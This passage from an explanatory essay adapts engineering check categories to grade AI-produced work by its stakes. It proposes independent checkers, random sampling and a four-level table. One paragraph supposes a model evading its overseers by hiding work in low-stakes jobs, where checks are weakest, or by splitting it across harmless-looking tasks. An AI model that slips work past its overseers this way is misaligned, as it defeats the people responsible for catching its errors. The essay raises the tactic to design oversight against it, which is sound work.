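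The example leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also reject 5% of sound work, reviewing everything once produces about 48 groundless objections along with the 30 justified ones. The example also assumes that re-deriving a result takes more effort than reviewing it, which is often untrue when a second AI model can redo the work.

### Grading AI work by its stakes

Structural engineers have begun to apply the British check categories to language models. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* requires a qualified human checker for category 0 and 1 designs, and strongly discourages relying on a model instead. For categories 2 and 3, the designer must record which model they used, and the checker must not use that model or any tool based on it. Many firms' in-house tools run on the same few commercial models, so two products with different names may miss the same errors.

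Some of this advice is dated. To show that models are unreliable at arithmetic, the Institution of Structural Engineers quotes an answer GPT-4 gave in June 2025. But the Institution's reason for keeping the designer's and checker's models separate still holds for newer models.

The next table adapts the four categories to AI work in general. It is an illustration and not an established standard.

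| Category | Work it might cover | Who checks | What the check includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work whose errors are cheap and easy to undo, such as an internal summary | Another model, or the same one without the maker's conversation | A review of every job, with a person reading a random sample |
| 1 | Routine work by a standard method, where errors have moderate costs | A person, with a model from another family | The person reviews the brief and the reasoning, and the model derives the result again |
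| 2 | Work that departs from a standard method, or whose errors are costly to undo | A separate team with different models and tools | The full sequence, including reading the reasoning when the results agree |
| 3 | Work whose errors could kill people or can't be undone, or that is new in kind | A separate organisation that the maker did not choose | The full sequence using a different method, a machine-checked proof where possible, and a list of what the check left out |

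The Category 0 check is weaker here than in CG 300, which requires a second engineer to do a fresh analysis even for a small culvert. That would be hard to justify for every internal summary, but a lighter check may miss small errors that add up. A bridge designer produces one bridge at a time, whereas a model may do the same small job hundreds of thousands of times. If it makes the same £100 mistake in 5% of 400,000 invoices, the mistakes cost £2 million in total, even though no single invoice matters much.

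Overseers should therefore grade the batch as a whole rather than each job separately. A random sample of 100 invoices has a 99.4% chance of including at least one with the mistake, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Someone also has to assign the categories, and the maker usually has a reason to prefer a low one. When there are too many jobs for people to sort, a program has to do it, and if it puts a dangerous job in category 0, that job never gets the stricter checks. A job's category can change after the check. For example, an internal summary may later be used as evidence that a factory is safe. Anyone who reuses old work for a new purpose therefore needs to categorize it again.

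The categories are also designed for honest mistakes. A model trying to get something past its overseers could put it in low-stakes work, where the checks are weakest, or spread it over several jobs that each look harmless. Bridge engineers seldom have to plan for a designer who does this. Checking random samples offers some protection, but overseers would also have to consider what the model could do with the access each job gives it.

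Category 3 may be the hardest to put into practice. Few companies make the most capable models, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies still share many of their errors. Hiring a second firm that uses a different company's model may therefore add less independence than it seems to. For the most advanced work, nobody may be able to settle a disagreement between the maker and the checker. The overseer then has to narrow the task or not rely on the result.
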